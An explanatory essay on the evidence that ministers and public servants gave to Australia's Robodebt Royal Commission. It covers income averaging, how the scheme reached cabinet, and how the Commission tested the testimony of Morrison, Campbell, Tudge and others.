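# Evidence of ministers and officials at the Robodebt Royal Commission

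## What the Commission had to decide and how it tested evidence

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and raised debts against current and former recipients of income support using a method that social security law did not permit. In August 2022, three months after a change of government, the Governor-General appointed Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland, to conduct a royal commission into the scheme. A royal commission is a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents. It makes findings and recommendations but cannot convict or punish anyone. The witnesses included Scott Morrison, who had been prime minister until that May, several of his former ministers, and the public servants who had designed, run and defended the scheme.

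### Income averaging

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings as they go, and someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is entitled to more help in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and ran the scheme, could also obtain income figures from the tax office. Those figures gave only a total for the period an employer had nominated, often the whole financial year. Income averaging divides an annual total by 26 and treats the result as what the person earned in every fortnight of the year.

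A person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stop work and spend the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this to $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have underreported their income by $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The resulting debt is the amount of benefit DHS would have withheld if the person had earned that $1,000, although they actually owe nothing. The errors don't cancel out over the year, because the person claimed no benefits in the fortnights when averaging understates their earnings.

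Deanna Amato, whose Federal Court case forced the government to concede that the scheme was unlawful, told the Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then studied on a student payment. Uneven income like hers was common. An expert who analysed departmental data for the Commission reported on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of young people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income across a financial year. The figure was about 5% for people on Newstart, the main unemployment payment.

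The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six of the witnesses. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), says DHS compared the averaged figure with the reported one, invited the recipient to rebut the difference, and demanded repayment if the recipient failed to. The overview chapter of the Royal Commission's report, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), says DHS also averaged the income of people who simply agreed with the tax office's total, so they could receive a false debt for confirming a correct annual figure.

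DHS used averaging before Robodebt, which complicated the testimony. It had matched its records against tax data for years, but officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, asked employers for details. They averaged in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt automatically averaged income where discrepancies were unexplained, starting from a pool of 866,857 possible overpayments. A witness who said averaging was not new was therefore partly right, and counsel had to establish which practice the witness meant.

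### Who held office, and what they might have known

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law, while DHS delivered the payments. Justin Greggery KC, the Commission's senior barrister, explained in his lecture *Justice for Robodebt* (2023) that each department had its own minister and its own secretary, the most senior public servant in a department. Budget proposals from either department went to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee through the Minister for Social Services.

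| Person | Office | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | December 2014 to September 2015 |
| | Treasurer | September 2015 to August 2018 |
| | Prime Minister | August 2018 to May 2022 |
| Marise Payne | Minister for Human Services | September 2013 to September 2015 |
| Christian Porter | Minister for Social Services | September 2015 to December 2017 |
| Stuart Robert | Minister for Human Services | September 2015 to February 2016 |
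| | Minister for Government Services | May 2019 to 2021 |
| Alan Tudge | Minister for Human Services | February 2016 to December 2017 |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | April 2011 to September 2017 |
| | Secretary, DSS | September 2017 to July 2021 |
| Renée Leon | Secretary, DHS | October 2017 to early 2020 |

Porter also acted in Tudge's place while Tudge was on leave over Christmas 2016. Two entries differ from *Operation Myrtleford*. It dates Campbell's appointment to DSS to December 2017, although it also dates her predecessor's departure to September. It also gives Robert the social services title in 2019, when Anne Ruston held it.

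The law was no longer in doubt when the hearings opened. The Solicitor-General had advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income, and the Commonwealth had then conceded Amato's case. Greggery tendered that advice as his first exhibit. The terms of reference asked how, by whom and why the government had set up the scheme, and how it had dealt with risks, concerns and complaints. The Commission therefore had to establish which ministers and officials knew that averaging was unlawful or inaccurate, and when.

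Knowing that the scheme was unlawful mostly meant having seen or heard of legal advice. DSS lawyers had warned in late 2014 that using averaging to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security law, and the Commission traced who received that warning and who passed it on. But anyone with some idea of how casual workers are paid could tell that the scheme was inaccurate. A minister might credibly claim to have known nothing of wrong debts in early 2015, when the scheme was still a proposal. That claim was much harder to believe about January 2017, after weeks of news reports about people with demonstrably false debts.

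### The hearings

The main hearings took place in Brisbane in four blocks, which the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Hearings* page dates as follows:

- Block 1, 31 October to 11 November 2022
- Block 2, 5 to 16 December 2022
- Block 3, 23 January to 3 February 2023
- Block 4, 20 February to 10 March 2023

The Robodebt Royal Commission counted 46 hearing days, including an opening hearing in September 2022 and an online directions hearing in October. In *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published on the day it reported, the Commission listed 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and 5,050 pages of transcript. The hearings averaged a little over two and a half hours per witness. The Commonwealth produced more than 958,000 documents.

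Many of those documents came late. Greggery recalled wanting to postpone the first block of hearings a week before it began, because there were too many unknowns and document production was "frustratingly complicated and late". Holmes refused, telling him that an inquiry was not supposed to know everything at the start. The early witnesses therefore gave evidence while documents were still arriving.

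### How the Commission tested what witnesses said

Holmes issued 200 notices to give information and 180 notices to produce documents. Under the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Practice Guideline* on witnesses, a written statement or a reply to a notice normally served as the witness's main evidence. At the hearing, the witness took an oath or affirmation, adopted the statement, and answered questions from counsel assisting, the barristers who question witnesses on behalf of a royal commission. The witness's own lawyer could then ask questions with the Commissioner's permission, and counsel assisting could ask further questions about anything that arose. Because the written statement committed the witness to an account, counsel could compare that account with emails from the time.

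Counsel assisting decided whom to call, in what order, and which documents to tender. No one else had a general right to question witnesses. Under the *Practice Guideline* on cross-examination, anyone who wanted to question a witness had to apply by 11 am on the previous business day, listing the topics or questions, the time required and the reason for their interest. They could apply late if a topic came up in oral evidence. Holmes allowed cross-examination only as far as she thought it would help her inquiry. This restricted people whose reputations were at stake, but such limits are usual in an inquiry, where nobody is prosecuting a case.

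As a further safeguard after the hearings, the Commission's solicitors sent anyone who faced possible criticism a confidential notice of potential adverse findings, which drew attention to the evidence against them. Recipients could reply in writing, saying which facts they disputed and why, with reference to exhibits. The guideline on this process, which the Attorney-General's Department (2023) released under freedom of information law, also said that the Commission did not plan to hold more hearings on disputed facts, given the time left to report.

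Holmes applied the Briginshaw standard, named after a 1938 High Court decision, to findings that could seriously damage a reputation. The test is still the balance of probabilities, meaning that a fact needs only to be more likely than not, but a serious finding needs correspondingly strong evidence. This is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A routine email, for example, might be enough to fix the date of a meeting but fall well short of proving that a departmental secretary had knowingly misled cabinet. In a parliamentary exchange after the report came out, the minister Bill Shorten cited Holmes's statement that she had reached no conclusion without "a high degree of satisfaction" as to the evidence (Byrnes and Shorten, *Questions Without Notice*, 2023). Shorten was defending her against Morrison, his political opponent, but he was summarising a passage in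 the report's introduction.

### Why the documents carried so much weight

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a summary of the report, quotes emails and briefs at length because, it says, direct evidence of what happened was "so lacking". This was partly because the events of 2015 were seven years old. Greggery accepted that memories had faded, but he regarded some claims of memory loss "with great scepticism", given how significant the scheme had been and how invested in it those witnesses were. He also found more gaps in the departments' records than he had expected. Officials had sometimes left unwelcome legal advice in draft, so that no final version existed.

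An email written in 2015 is useful evidence because its author was not preparing for a royal commission. It can show who received a warning and on what day, but it is weaker evidence that the person read or understood the warning. Similarly, a changed draft does not show why somebody changed it. The Commission had to infer these things, and much of the later dispute over its findings is about whether the documents supported its inferences.

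### What the Commission could not use

Parliamentary privilege prevented the Commission from using some obvious material. Officials had defended Robodebt before a Senate committee in March 2017, and both the recording and the DHS submission were public. But section 16(3) of the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 forbids courts and tribunals from questioning the truth or good faith of anything said in parliamentary proceedings, or drawing inferences from it. Greggery treated the Commission as bound by that rule, so counsel could not suggest to a witness that they had misled the Senate. He thought the loss was small because other documents covered the same matters.

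In November 2022 the Commonwealth's lawyers argued that cabinet confidentiality could outweigh the public interest in producing particular documents, and asked Holmes to consider them one by one. The New Daily (2022) reported that the argument delayed the evidence of senior public servants. A month later, according to InDaily Queensland's *Morrison's robodebt inquiry bid to release secret Cabinet documents* (2022), Morrison's barrister, James Renwick, complained that his client would face "considerable difficulties" in giving evidence without referring to papers that the Commonwealth had redacted. Renwick argued that if Morrison said he had acted because of a certain document, and the Commission did not have it, Holmes could never make a finding on all the evidence.

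Holmes said she was "puzzled" by the application. She accepted that Renwick had a good argument on three specific items, but did not see that it applied to the rest. She also observed that ministers are presumed to share responsibility for cabinet decisions, which made it less clear how the papers would help any one of them. Renwick answered that Morrison's reputation was at stake. The Commission set a private hearing on the matter for 8 December, six days before Morrison was due to appear. Renwick's general point has some force, because an inquiry into what a minister knew needs the documents the minister was reading.

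Legal professional privilege, which ordinarily keeps a client's legal advice secret, was less of an obstacle. The Commonwealth waived it over the Solicitor-General's advice, and the Commission could also examine the departments' internal legal advice. Without that material, it could hardly have established who had been warned about the law.

The last restriction was on how testimony could be used in later proceedings. A witness before a royal commission generally cannot refuse to answer because the answer might be self-incriminating. In return, section 6DD of the Royal Commissions Act 1902 prevents a witness's testimony from being used against them in court, except in a prosecution under the Act itself, such as one for giving false evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported a similar bar on using admissions made in its own investigation. Holmes could therefore base a finding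 on an answer given in the Brisbane hearings that a prosecutor generally could not use against the witness.

### Mistaken, not accepted, untrue

The Commission's findings about witnesses' evidence varied a good deal in strength, but press reports often treated any criticism of that evidence as an accusation of lying. A witness can honestly give mistaken evidence, for example by putting a meeting in the wrong month when a diary shows the correct date.

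When the Commissioner does not accept evidence, it has failed to persuade her. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS, received internal advice in January 2017 that the law did not permit averaging to calculate debts. She testified that she had assigned another lawyer to review the advice. No record of that assignment emerged, and the Commission rejected her evidence on the point. Such a rejection removes the witness's explanation but does not by itself prove that the witness invented it.

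A finding that evidence was untrue goes further, since it asserts that what the witness said was false. Holmes made such a finding about Morrison's claim that he had been told DHS had an established practice of averaging tax data when a recipient did not respond and there was no other evidence. Whether a witness knew the statement was false is a separate question about state of mind, where the Briginshaw standard is most demanding. A finding that one statement was untrue also does not settle whether the rest of the witness's evidence should be accepted. The New Daily (2023) reported that Holmes accepted Morrison's evidence that his department should have advised him of potential legal problems. Morrison immediately rejected the adverse finding, and in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) he maintained that the later investigation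 had shown his evidence was not untrue.

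## Evidence on how the scheme reached cabinet, November and December 2022

In February 2015 DHS told ministers that its plan would need new legislation. In March the plan went to cabinet with an assurance that no legislation was required and without any mention of averaging. Counsel assisting spent much of the first two hearing blocks asking witnesses how this had happened and whether they had noticed the change.

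### The paper trail

DHS officials set out the main features of the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, six months before Morrison became Minister for Social Services. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, they did not identify legislation as an obstacle. DHS described the idea to DSS in October, and DSS asked its own lawyers about it. In November the lawyers advised that it "may not be consistent with the legislative framework" (quoted in JURIST, 2023), pointing to the Social Security Act's use of actual fortnightly income. At the same time, DSS also had blunter policy advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that debts calculated that way might be wrong.

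The Commission found no evidence that DSS gave DHS the 2014 advice at the time. But DHS knew the advice's conclusion by 12 February 2015, when it sent Morrison the Executive Minute, with a copy for Payne. The minute contained four compliance proposals. Under the one that became Robodebt, DHS would apply tax data for 2010 to 2013 to 866,857 people through an online process, for estimated gross savings of $1.2 billion. DHS reported DSS's advice that "legislative change would also be needed". It also noted that recipients could still provide evidence to correct the calculation. Greggery took this as an acknowledgment that the data could not be relied on to give accurate results.

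Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and work with DSS on the necessary changes to policy and law. A draft New Policy Proposal, the document that would seek funding from ministers, followed eleven days later. It did not mention legal risks and stated that legislation was not required. The version that went to cabinet also did not mention averaging, and it stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March.

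DHS still planned 866,857 reviews, and the estimated savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. In the overview reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, Holmes reasoned that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the proposal no longer entailed averaging. She also explained that legislation would have been awkward because Parliament would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the government could expect opposition. This gives officials in general a reason to avoid the subject, but it doesn't show who decided to avoid it.

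### Withnell, Wilson and Golightly

The Commission called Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for business integrity, a central figure in formulating the proposal's language. The technology publication Information Age later reported him as saying that the revised proposal would use averaging as a "last resort", as DHS had done for decades. In his account, staff would do most assessments manually, so the law would not need to change.

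This was very hard to believe, because Withnell knew that DHS had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, and the proposal called for about 867,000 reviews over three years. Even at 30,000 a year, the reviews would have taken almost 29 years. The Commission found that he knew averaging was still part of the plan and that DSS had advised against its legality, and that he did nothing to ensure cabinet was properly informed. He later gave evidence that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026).

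Serena Wilson was a deputy secretary at DSS, the department that had raised the legal objection. The Canberra Times reported that she testified she learned only in January 2017 that averaging was part of the scheme. On her account, DSS had no reason to keep insisting on legislation in March 2015, because DHS appeared to have dropped averaging, the practice that required it.

The Commission did not accept this. It reasoned, as it did for everyone closely involved, that the number of reviews was the same, the savings were almost the same, and officials had taken the proposal to cabinet too quickly for a fundamental redesign. That inference is stronger against Withnell, who knew how few files his staff could review by hand, than against Wilson, who relied on DHS to explain its own operations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later accepted that Wilson had believed averaging was gone when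 the proposal was being prepared. But it thought she had probably learned otherwise soon after cabinet approved the proposal, which was still well before January 2017.

Much of the evidence concerned Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary in charge of developing the scheme, who had died before the hearings. Campbell said she had delegated the work to Golightly. There was also evidence that Golightly had told Wilson that Morrison wanted a way to proceed without legislation. Morrison denied ever expressing that wish, and the officials who gave evidence to the later investigation said he had not expressed it to them. Golightly might have been passing on something she had heard, guessing at what the minister wanted, or using his name to get her way.

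Campbell could delegate the negotiations with DSS, but blaming Golightly did not explain why Campbell herself thought the legal problem had been solved. When investigators asked her in 2025 whether Golightly had told her that DSS no longer required legislation, Campbell said she did not recall this.

### Kathryn Campbell

Campbell first gave evidence on 11 November 2022. She accepted that she had known the contents of the Executive Minute, including DSS's view that the law would have to change. According to InDaily's *Senior bureaucrat's 'lack of curiosity' over robodebt legality* (2022), she admitted to a "lack of curiosity" about this and said she had not asked for details of the legal advice. She said this was because the proposal was at an early stage and because advising ministers on legislation was DSS's job.

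On 7 December Greggery asked Campbell how she could have spent weeks helping to develop the minute and then failed to notice a proposal that contradicted it. She answered that she had been thinking about the costings. She said that DHS was involved in 58 measures finally agreed in that budget, that she had relied on other people to run some of the processes, and that she wished she had picked up the changes. She accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead cabinet but denied having noticed this at the time. The New Daily (2023) reported that when she returned in March 2023 she agreed that it was a significant oversight and said that Coalition ministers had not pressured her.

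Holmes did not believe that Campbell had overlooked it. She relied on a series of contacts between Campbell and the budget papers:

- On 3 and 11 March officials gave Campbell drafts of the proposal. Holmes thought it likely that she had reviewed at least the second.
- On 12 March a colleague emailed her a wording change. It concerned a different proposal, but Holmes took it as a sign that Golightly was working closely with her on the budget proposals.
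- On 24 March Golightly told colleagues that Campbell had called with questions about some of the committee briefs. That afternoon the acting chief financial officer asked Campbell to approve the talking points.
- On 25 March Campbell, Golightly and Withnell briefed Payne for the committee meeting, which began at 4 pm.

Campbell was invited to that meeting and, in Holmes's view, had to know each proposal well enough to defend it. Campbell would therefore have seen that this one did not mention averaging and that its checklist ruled out any need for legislation. She had not consulted anyone about that need since Morrison signed the minute. Holmes considered that missing all this would be an "extraordinary oversight" for someone of Campbell's seniority and experience. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted to pursue it and the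 promised savings depended on averaging.

Campbell had several opportunities to notice in March, but the contacts from that month do not show that she did. The email of 12 March is particularly weak evidence because it was about something else. Her focus on costings was not much of an excuse, since she later accepted that the savings could not be achieved without averaging, the practice that had raised the legal problem. But if she assumed that the plan was the same as in February, unchanged savings would have given her no reason to compare the wording. Even if her evidence is unconvincing, that does not prove she kept quiet deliberately, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later declined to find that she had.

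### Marise Payne

Payne, who had been Minister for Human Services when cabinet approved the scheme, gave evidence on 13 December. She said she had known the law needed to change for the scheme to operate legally, but was not sure why Morrison had not known, according to The Squiz's *Morrison in the hotseat* (2022). This is consistent with the Executive Minute, which went to both ministers. Her reported evidence does not show what she thought of the March proposal. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) lists exhibits that include briefs on that proposal and the attendance sheet for the committee meeting. Payne was not among the six people Holmes referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

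### Scott Morrison's day in the witness box

Morrison appeared the next day. InDaily's *Morrison grilled at robodebt Royal Commission* (2022) reported that he had to be told several times to stay on topic and listen to the questions. According to The Guardian (2022), he testified that he had never seen the 2014 advice, that it was outrageous that nobody had given it to him, and that there would have been no Robodebt if someone had.

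Morrison had, however, signed a brief containing the advice's conclusion, with a circle around the word "pursue". He described that brief as an early step in a proposal still under development. Departments often flagged problems at that stage, he said, and the cabinet process existed to resolve them before ministers made a decision. The final submission contained 51 new proposals, and he had trusted his department to check them.

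Holmes tested this by asking Morrison what power DHS would have had to demand income details from people who had left benefits years earlier, according to the transcript published by the blog North Coast Voices (2022). Morrison, who had said he was familiar with the legislation, cited sections 63 and 192 of the administration Act and called this his "plain English understanding". Holmes pointed out that section 63 covered people who were receiving or claiming a payment. Morrison said whether it extended to past recipients was "open to interpretation". She told him that under section 69 DHS could go back only 13 weeks for people no longer on benefits.

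Morrison's knowledge of the Act made it harder to explain why he had not asked about a change to it, and Holmes told him so. His own department had advised him in February that legislation was necessary and in March that it was not, and she asked why he had not questioned how that had happened. He replied that he had not thought it necessary because the department had affirmed its advice so strongly.

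Morrison also said that the proposal would in all likelihood not have gone ahead if it had still required legislation. That supports his claim that the 2014 advice would have stopped the scheme. It also makes his lack of interest in the requirement's disappearance between February and March harder to understand, because the requirement would probably have changed his decision.

Information Age reported that counsel also asked about the Cabinet Handbook, which requires ministers to ensure that submissions give enough detail on risks and implementation. Counsel raised the position of the Department of Finance, which had wanted an evidence-based business case and had warned that some debts might be too old to recover. Morrison had not asked for clarification about the time limit on recovery.

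His most contested evidence was that he had been told averaging was an established practice at DHS. He called it a "foundational way" in which the department worked. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten Question Time transcript* records Shorten quoting that phrase to Parliament.

### Why Holmes rejected his evidence

Holmes compared this claim with Morrison's own testimony that the Executive Minute was his only source of information at that point. In the minute, DHS described its existing reviews as manual, staff-intensive work in which officers obtained information from recipients and third parties. It also said that the legal requirement to apply income fortnightly limited its ability to change that process. If the minute was his only source, Morrison could not have learned that DHS routinely raised debts by averaging. Wilson and three other DSS officials also testified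 that they knew of no longstanding practice of that kind. Holmes therefore rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging "as contemplated in the Executive Minute" was established practice.

The Commissioner based her finding that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled on his failure to inquire, not on a false statement. She reasoned that he knew from the minute that averaging was the main basis of the new approach and that DSS considered legislative change necessary. The New Policy Proposal then reversed the legal position without explanation. Because the subject fell within his department's responsibilities and the Cabinet Handbook made ministers responsible for the accuracy of advice presented under their names, she concluded that he was not entitled to rely on the new document without asking why DSS had apparently changed its mind. By taking the proposal to cabinet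 without asking, he failed to ensure that his colleagues knew what it entailed and that it was lawful.

Holmes thought that if Morrison had asked the question, Wilson would have told him DHS had ostensibly reversed its position on averaging. Although that answer might have reassured a minister who knew little about the plan, Morrison's own evidence was that he regarded averaging as a normal part of how DHS worked. Hearing that DHS had dropped it should have prompted him to ask how the scheme could still produce the same savings.

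### Morrison's reply to Parliament

In *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, delivered on 31 July, Morrison (2023) rejected the adverse findings against him as "unfounded and wrong". He argued that requiring ministers to re-examine every detail of their departments' submissions would make executive government unworkable. He said the New Policy Proposal, with a checklist authorised by the secretary of DSS, had superseded the earlier minute. More than 30 of the 51 proposals in the submission had been marked as needing some type of legislation, so when the department stated that this one did not, he argued, he was entitled to think it had checked.

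This last point has merit, because the department was evidently willing to tell Morrison when a proposal needed legislation, which gave him some reason to trust it when it said otherwise. Holmes's recommendations also suggest that the process gave ministers too little information. She proposed that any legal advice on whether a proposal needed legislative change accompany it to cabinet, and that the checklist make clear what advice was being given and by whom. Even so, Morrison had been told in February that this proposal required a change in the law, and none of the other 50 is known to have come with a signed brief that contradicted its checklist.

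He also rejected a finding that he had pressured officials in a way that discouraged frank advice. He said that DHS had begun work on the idea before he arrived, and that ministers routinely asked departments to identify savings before a budget. The June 2014 minute supports his account of where the idea came from, but it is less relevant to how officials behaved once he was the minister and had announced, in January 2015, that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

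Morrison accused the Commission of reversing the onus of proof in finding that his evidence was untrue. He cited the observation in the Ombudsman's 2017 report that DHS had always had a process for averaging tax data to calculate debts. He also cited departmental letters going back to 1994, statistics on debts raised solely by averaging under Labor ministers, and sworn evidence that Golightly and her colleagues used to say it had been done this way for 30 years. He said there was therefore a "reasonable likelihood" that officials had told him the same thing.

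Some averaging did predate Robodebt, as the Commission accepted. It also accepted that Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two DHS officials who worked on the proposal, honestly saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one. Someone at DHS could therefore have told Morrison in good faith that averaging was not new. The ignorance of the four DSS officials is weak evidence against him, since DHS processed the debts.

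Later evidence suggests that the practice was more common than the Commission had understood. Services Australia, formerly DHS, sampled cases from 2003 to 2020 and found 1,117 income updates that had led to a determined debt or a tribunal decision on arrears. Staff had used apportionment, a method closely related to averaging, in 714 of them. In 457 of those, the file already held enough evidence for an informed calculation. The sample includes the Robodebt years, so these totals do not show how often staff used the method before 2015.

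None of this fully answers the finding. Holmes had rejected a claim about averaging as the Executive Minute contemplated it, applied automatically to people who did not respond, without an officer first looking for other evidence. Her finding was also about what Morrison had been told. In Parliament he defended his evidence partly by arguing that officials had probably told him, which is weaker than remembering that they did. He did not explain how this fitted with his testimony that the minute had been his only source. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that averaging as a last resort had been a longstanding practice, but considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told Morrison so before cabinet approved the scheme.

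## Evidence on how the scheme was defended and ended, January to March 2023

DHS began running the full online version of Robodebt in July 2016, and by December recipients were publicly disputing their debts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The scheme continued for almost three more years, and in the last two hearing blocks counsel asked ministers and officials why.

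On 6 January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin wrote in the Sydney Morning Herald that averaging consistently produced false debts. Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report show that this criticism had reached Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, by the next day. On 7 January Tudge had a long phone call with Golightly about averaging and when DHS used it. That evening he told the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, who had forwarded him the article, that it was "not correct" that DHS simply spread income figures from the tax office evenly over 26 fortnights. He also had the article sent to Golightly, calling it the "clearest critique".

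Golightly told colleagues the next day that the system calculated a debt automatically if a recipient accepted the tax office's figures or did not respond, so Martin's criticism applied to those people. Holmes accepted that some of what DHS told Tudge that month was inaccurate.

### Tudge, Miller and the release of personal information

Rachelle Miller, Tudge's media adviser at the time, gave evidence on 31 January 2023, the day before he did. The minister's office had responded to the criticism by giving journalists information about people who owed money. Extracts from the Commission's report, reproduced on North Coast Voices, show that the office wanted "legitimate debts", "preferably large debts". The Australian ran an article based on such material on 26 January 2017. Tudge praised the "significant story" on radio that day without disclosing that his office was the source.

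In another case, DHS and the minister's office released information about a named person who had written an opinion piece about their welfare debt. DHS had not raised that debt under Robodebt. The Guardian, as quoted by North Coast Voices, reported that DHS sent a journalist three brief points about the person's history, which its lawyers had cleared. Tudge's office sent its own version with two quotes from him, and accidentally included two internal briefing documents.

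Miller testified that after this release "there were less people speaking out in the media, which was the intention". A witness from the Australian Council of Social Service, the main welfare advocacy body, also said it deterred people from complaining. Tudge justified the release by saying he had wanted to "correct the record". He conceded that, in hindsight, the information should have come from the department, not his office.

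Holmes accepted that ministers may defend unpopular policies and correct errors in reporting. But Tudge's office had given information to the press covertly and had corrected the record selectively. When DHS found that a debt was wrong, it contacted the recipient privately, while the minister's office publicised large debts that appeared genuine, which gave the impression that the system was working. Holmes concluded that Tudge had abused his power as a minister by using recipients' information to distract from and discourage criticism. She considered the abuse worse because many of the people likely to be deterred were vulnerable and depended on his department for their income.

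Holmes acknowledged that other things might have contributed to the fall in critical stories. Miller's evidence about the intention is more important. The choice of cases supports it, because an office that wanted only accurate reporting would also have had reason to publicise mistakes.

### What Tudge knew

Tudge told the Commission that he never thought to ask whether Robodebt was legal. The New Daily's *Robodebt failings not his responsibility, Alan Tudge says* (2023) reported that he left such questions to the Attorney-General and senior officials, and assumed they would have looked into any problem they saw.

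It was harder for Tudge to leave the scheme's accuracy to others, because on 10 January 2017 he learned that a long-serving worker at Centrelink, the part of DHS that dealt with welfare recipients, had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's finding that he dictated a response in less than 15 minutes without addressing the incorrect debts. He did ask Campbell to call him about the allegations. A summary of the worker's claims listed specific faults, including double-counted income and instructions that made it harder for staff to correct errors.

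The Commission found that Tudge knew DHS was issuing inaccurate debts, including through averaging. He also knew that many recipients had entered nothing into the online system and that their debts were likely to be wrong. His public statements about welfare cheating conflicted with his department's figures. A brief copied to him in December 2016 put fraud at 0.1% of the debt raised in 2015–16. Tudge did not specifically recall it, but Holmes inferred that he knew its contents because his adviser had told officials he would show it to Tudge.

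Under Tudge's changes, staff carried out a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, and from February to August 2017 DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Holmes accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but thought he also wanted to repair its reputation and avoid scrutiny of averaging itself. Tudge believed that cabinet's decision bound him to keep the scheme's basic features. Holmes accepted this, but pointed out that Tudge could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

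By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. He had asked DHS to investigate one of the deaths. DHS mainly checked whether staff had followed procedure, and missed that the man's file should have carried a vulnerability warning, although it had known since September 2015 that he had anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. The inadequate investigation may have reassured Tudge about that case, but it could not establish whether the scheme was safe for other people. Holmes criticised him for never ordering a comprehensive review of Robodebt or considering whether its effects on vulnerable people meant it should stop.

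Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services, relied on his general understanding that proposals went through legal checks before reaching cabinet. Holmes said this did not give him a rational basis for being satisfied that the scheme was lawful, because he did not know what the New Policy Proposal had said or whether it had mentioned averaging. He knew the scheme used averaging, even if he did not fully understand the process. She found he should at least have told DSS to show him any legal advice it held. That would have been a simple request, and DSS had the 2014 advice in its files.

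### Campbell's third appearance

Campbell gave evidence again on 7 March 2023. Johnson (2023), in *'I thought fairness had been achieved'*, described short sentences and one-word answers, often "no". Campbell said she had believed at the time that Robodebt was legal. According to The New Daily, she had not considered whether averaging was fair because she was concentrating on giving recipients an opportunity to engage with the system. Until January 2017 she had not considered that some might not engage. She had thought making sure they received the letters was enough for procedural fairness.

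DHS had known about this problem since its 2015 pilot, in which about 60% of recipients did not respond. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but according to an email that November, Withnell had decided it would not go to her. Holmes thought Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff might have been afraid to give her bad news. If her staff were afraid, Campbell's answer may have been truthful, but nobody in the department she ran would tell her that the scheme's main assumption had failed.

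Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that the process did not collect all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. On 25 January 2017 Campbell emailed staff about misrepresentations in the media and assured them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Commission found this assurance false. The assurance was also very close to the wording that had gone to cabinet in 2015.

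Taylor emailed Campbell because she feared that Campbell was being misled, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The exhibits on the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19* (2022) page include an email headed "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary". The public sector union had also written to Campbell on 19 January, saying that DHS was issuing debts without proof that they existed. The Commission had no evidence that Campbell replied to the union, and it found that she failed to engage with the concerns of either Taylor or the whistleblower. Taylor's fear that Campbell was being misled lends some support to Campbell's claim that she believed in the scheme, but Campbell could not say afterwards that nobody had warned her about wrong debts.

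**The halted legal advice.** Barry Jackson, the acting DHS secretary in early January 2017, kept hearing that DHS had always used averaging. As he usually did when told such things, he asked what authority there was for it. He raised this with Golightly on about 4 January and followed up by email on 6 January. By then, DHS had not obtained any legal advice, internal or external, on averaging as Robodebt used it.

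Paul Menzies-McVey, the acting chief lawyer, made the request a "top priority" and wanted a draft by 10 January. He asked his staff to identify the legal basis for averaging for each type of payment, and to say when DHS should instead use its powers to get detailed information from employers. He also wanted a summary for executives, and references that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was beginning an investigation, could use.

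The Commission found that Campbell learned of Jackson's request and told officials to stop responding to it because she feared that the Ombudsman would discover the scheme was unlawful. It relied on Jackson's evidence to find that Campbell knew of the request. The emails make the alleged motive plausible, since Golightly had warned Jackson that the Ombudsman's office might ask about the legislation. But they show what other officials expected, and are only indirect evidence of why Campbell acted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. DHS lawyers continued to discuss averaging later that January, but the executives never received written advice explaining how weak the department's position was.

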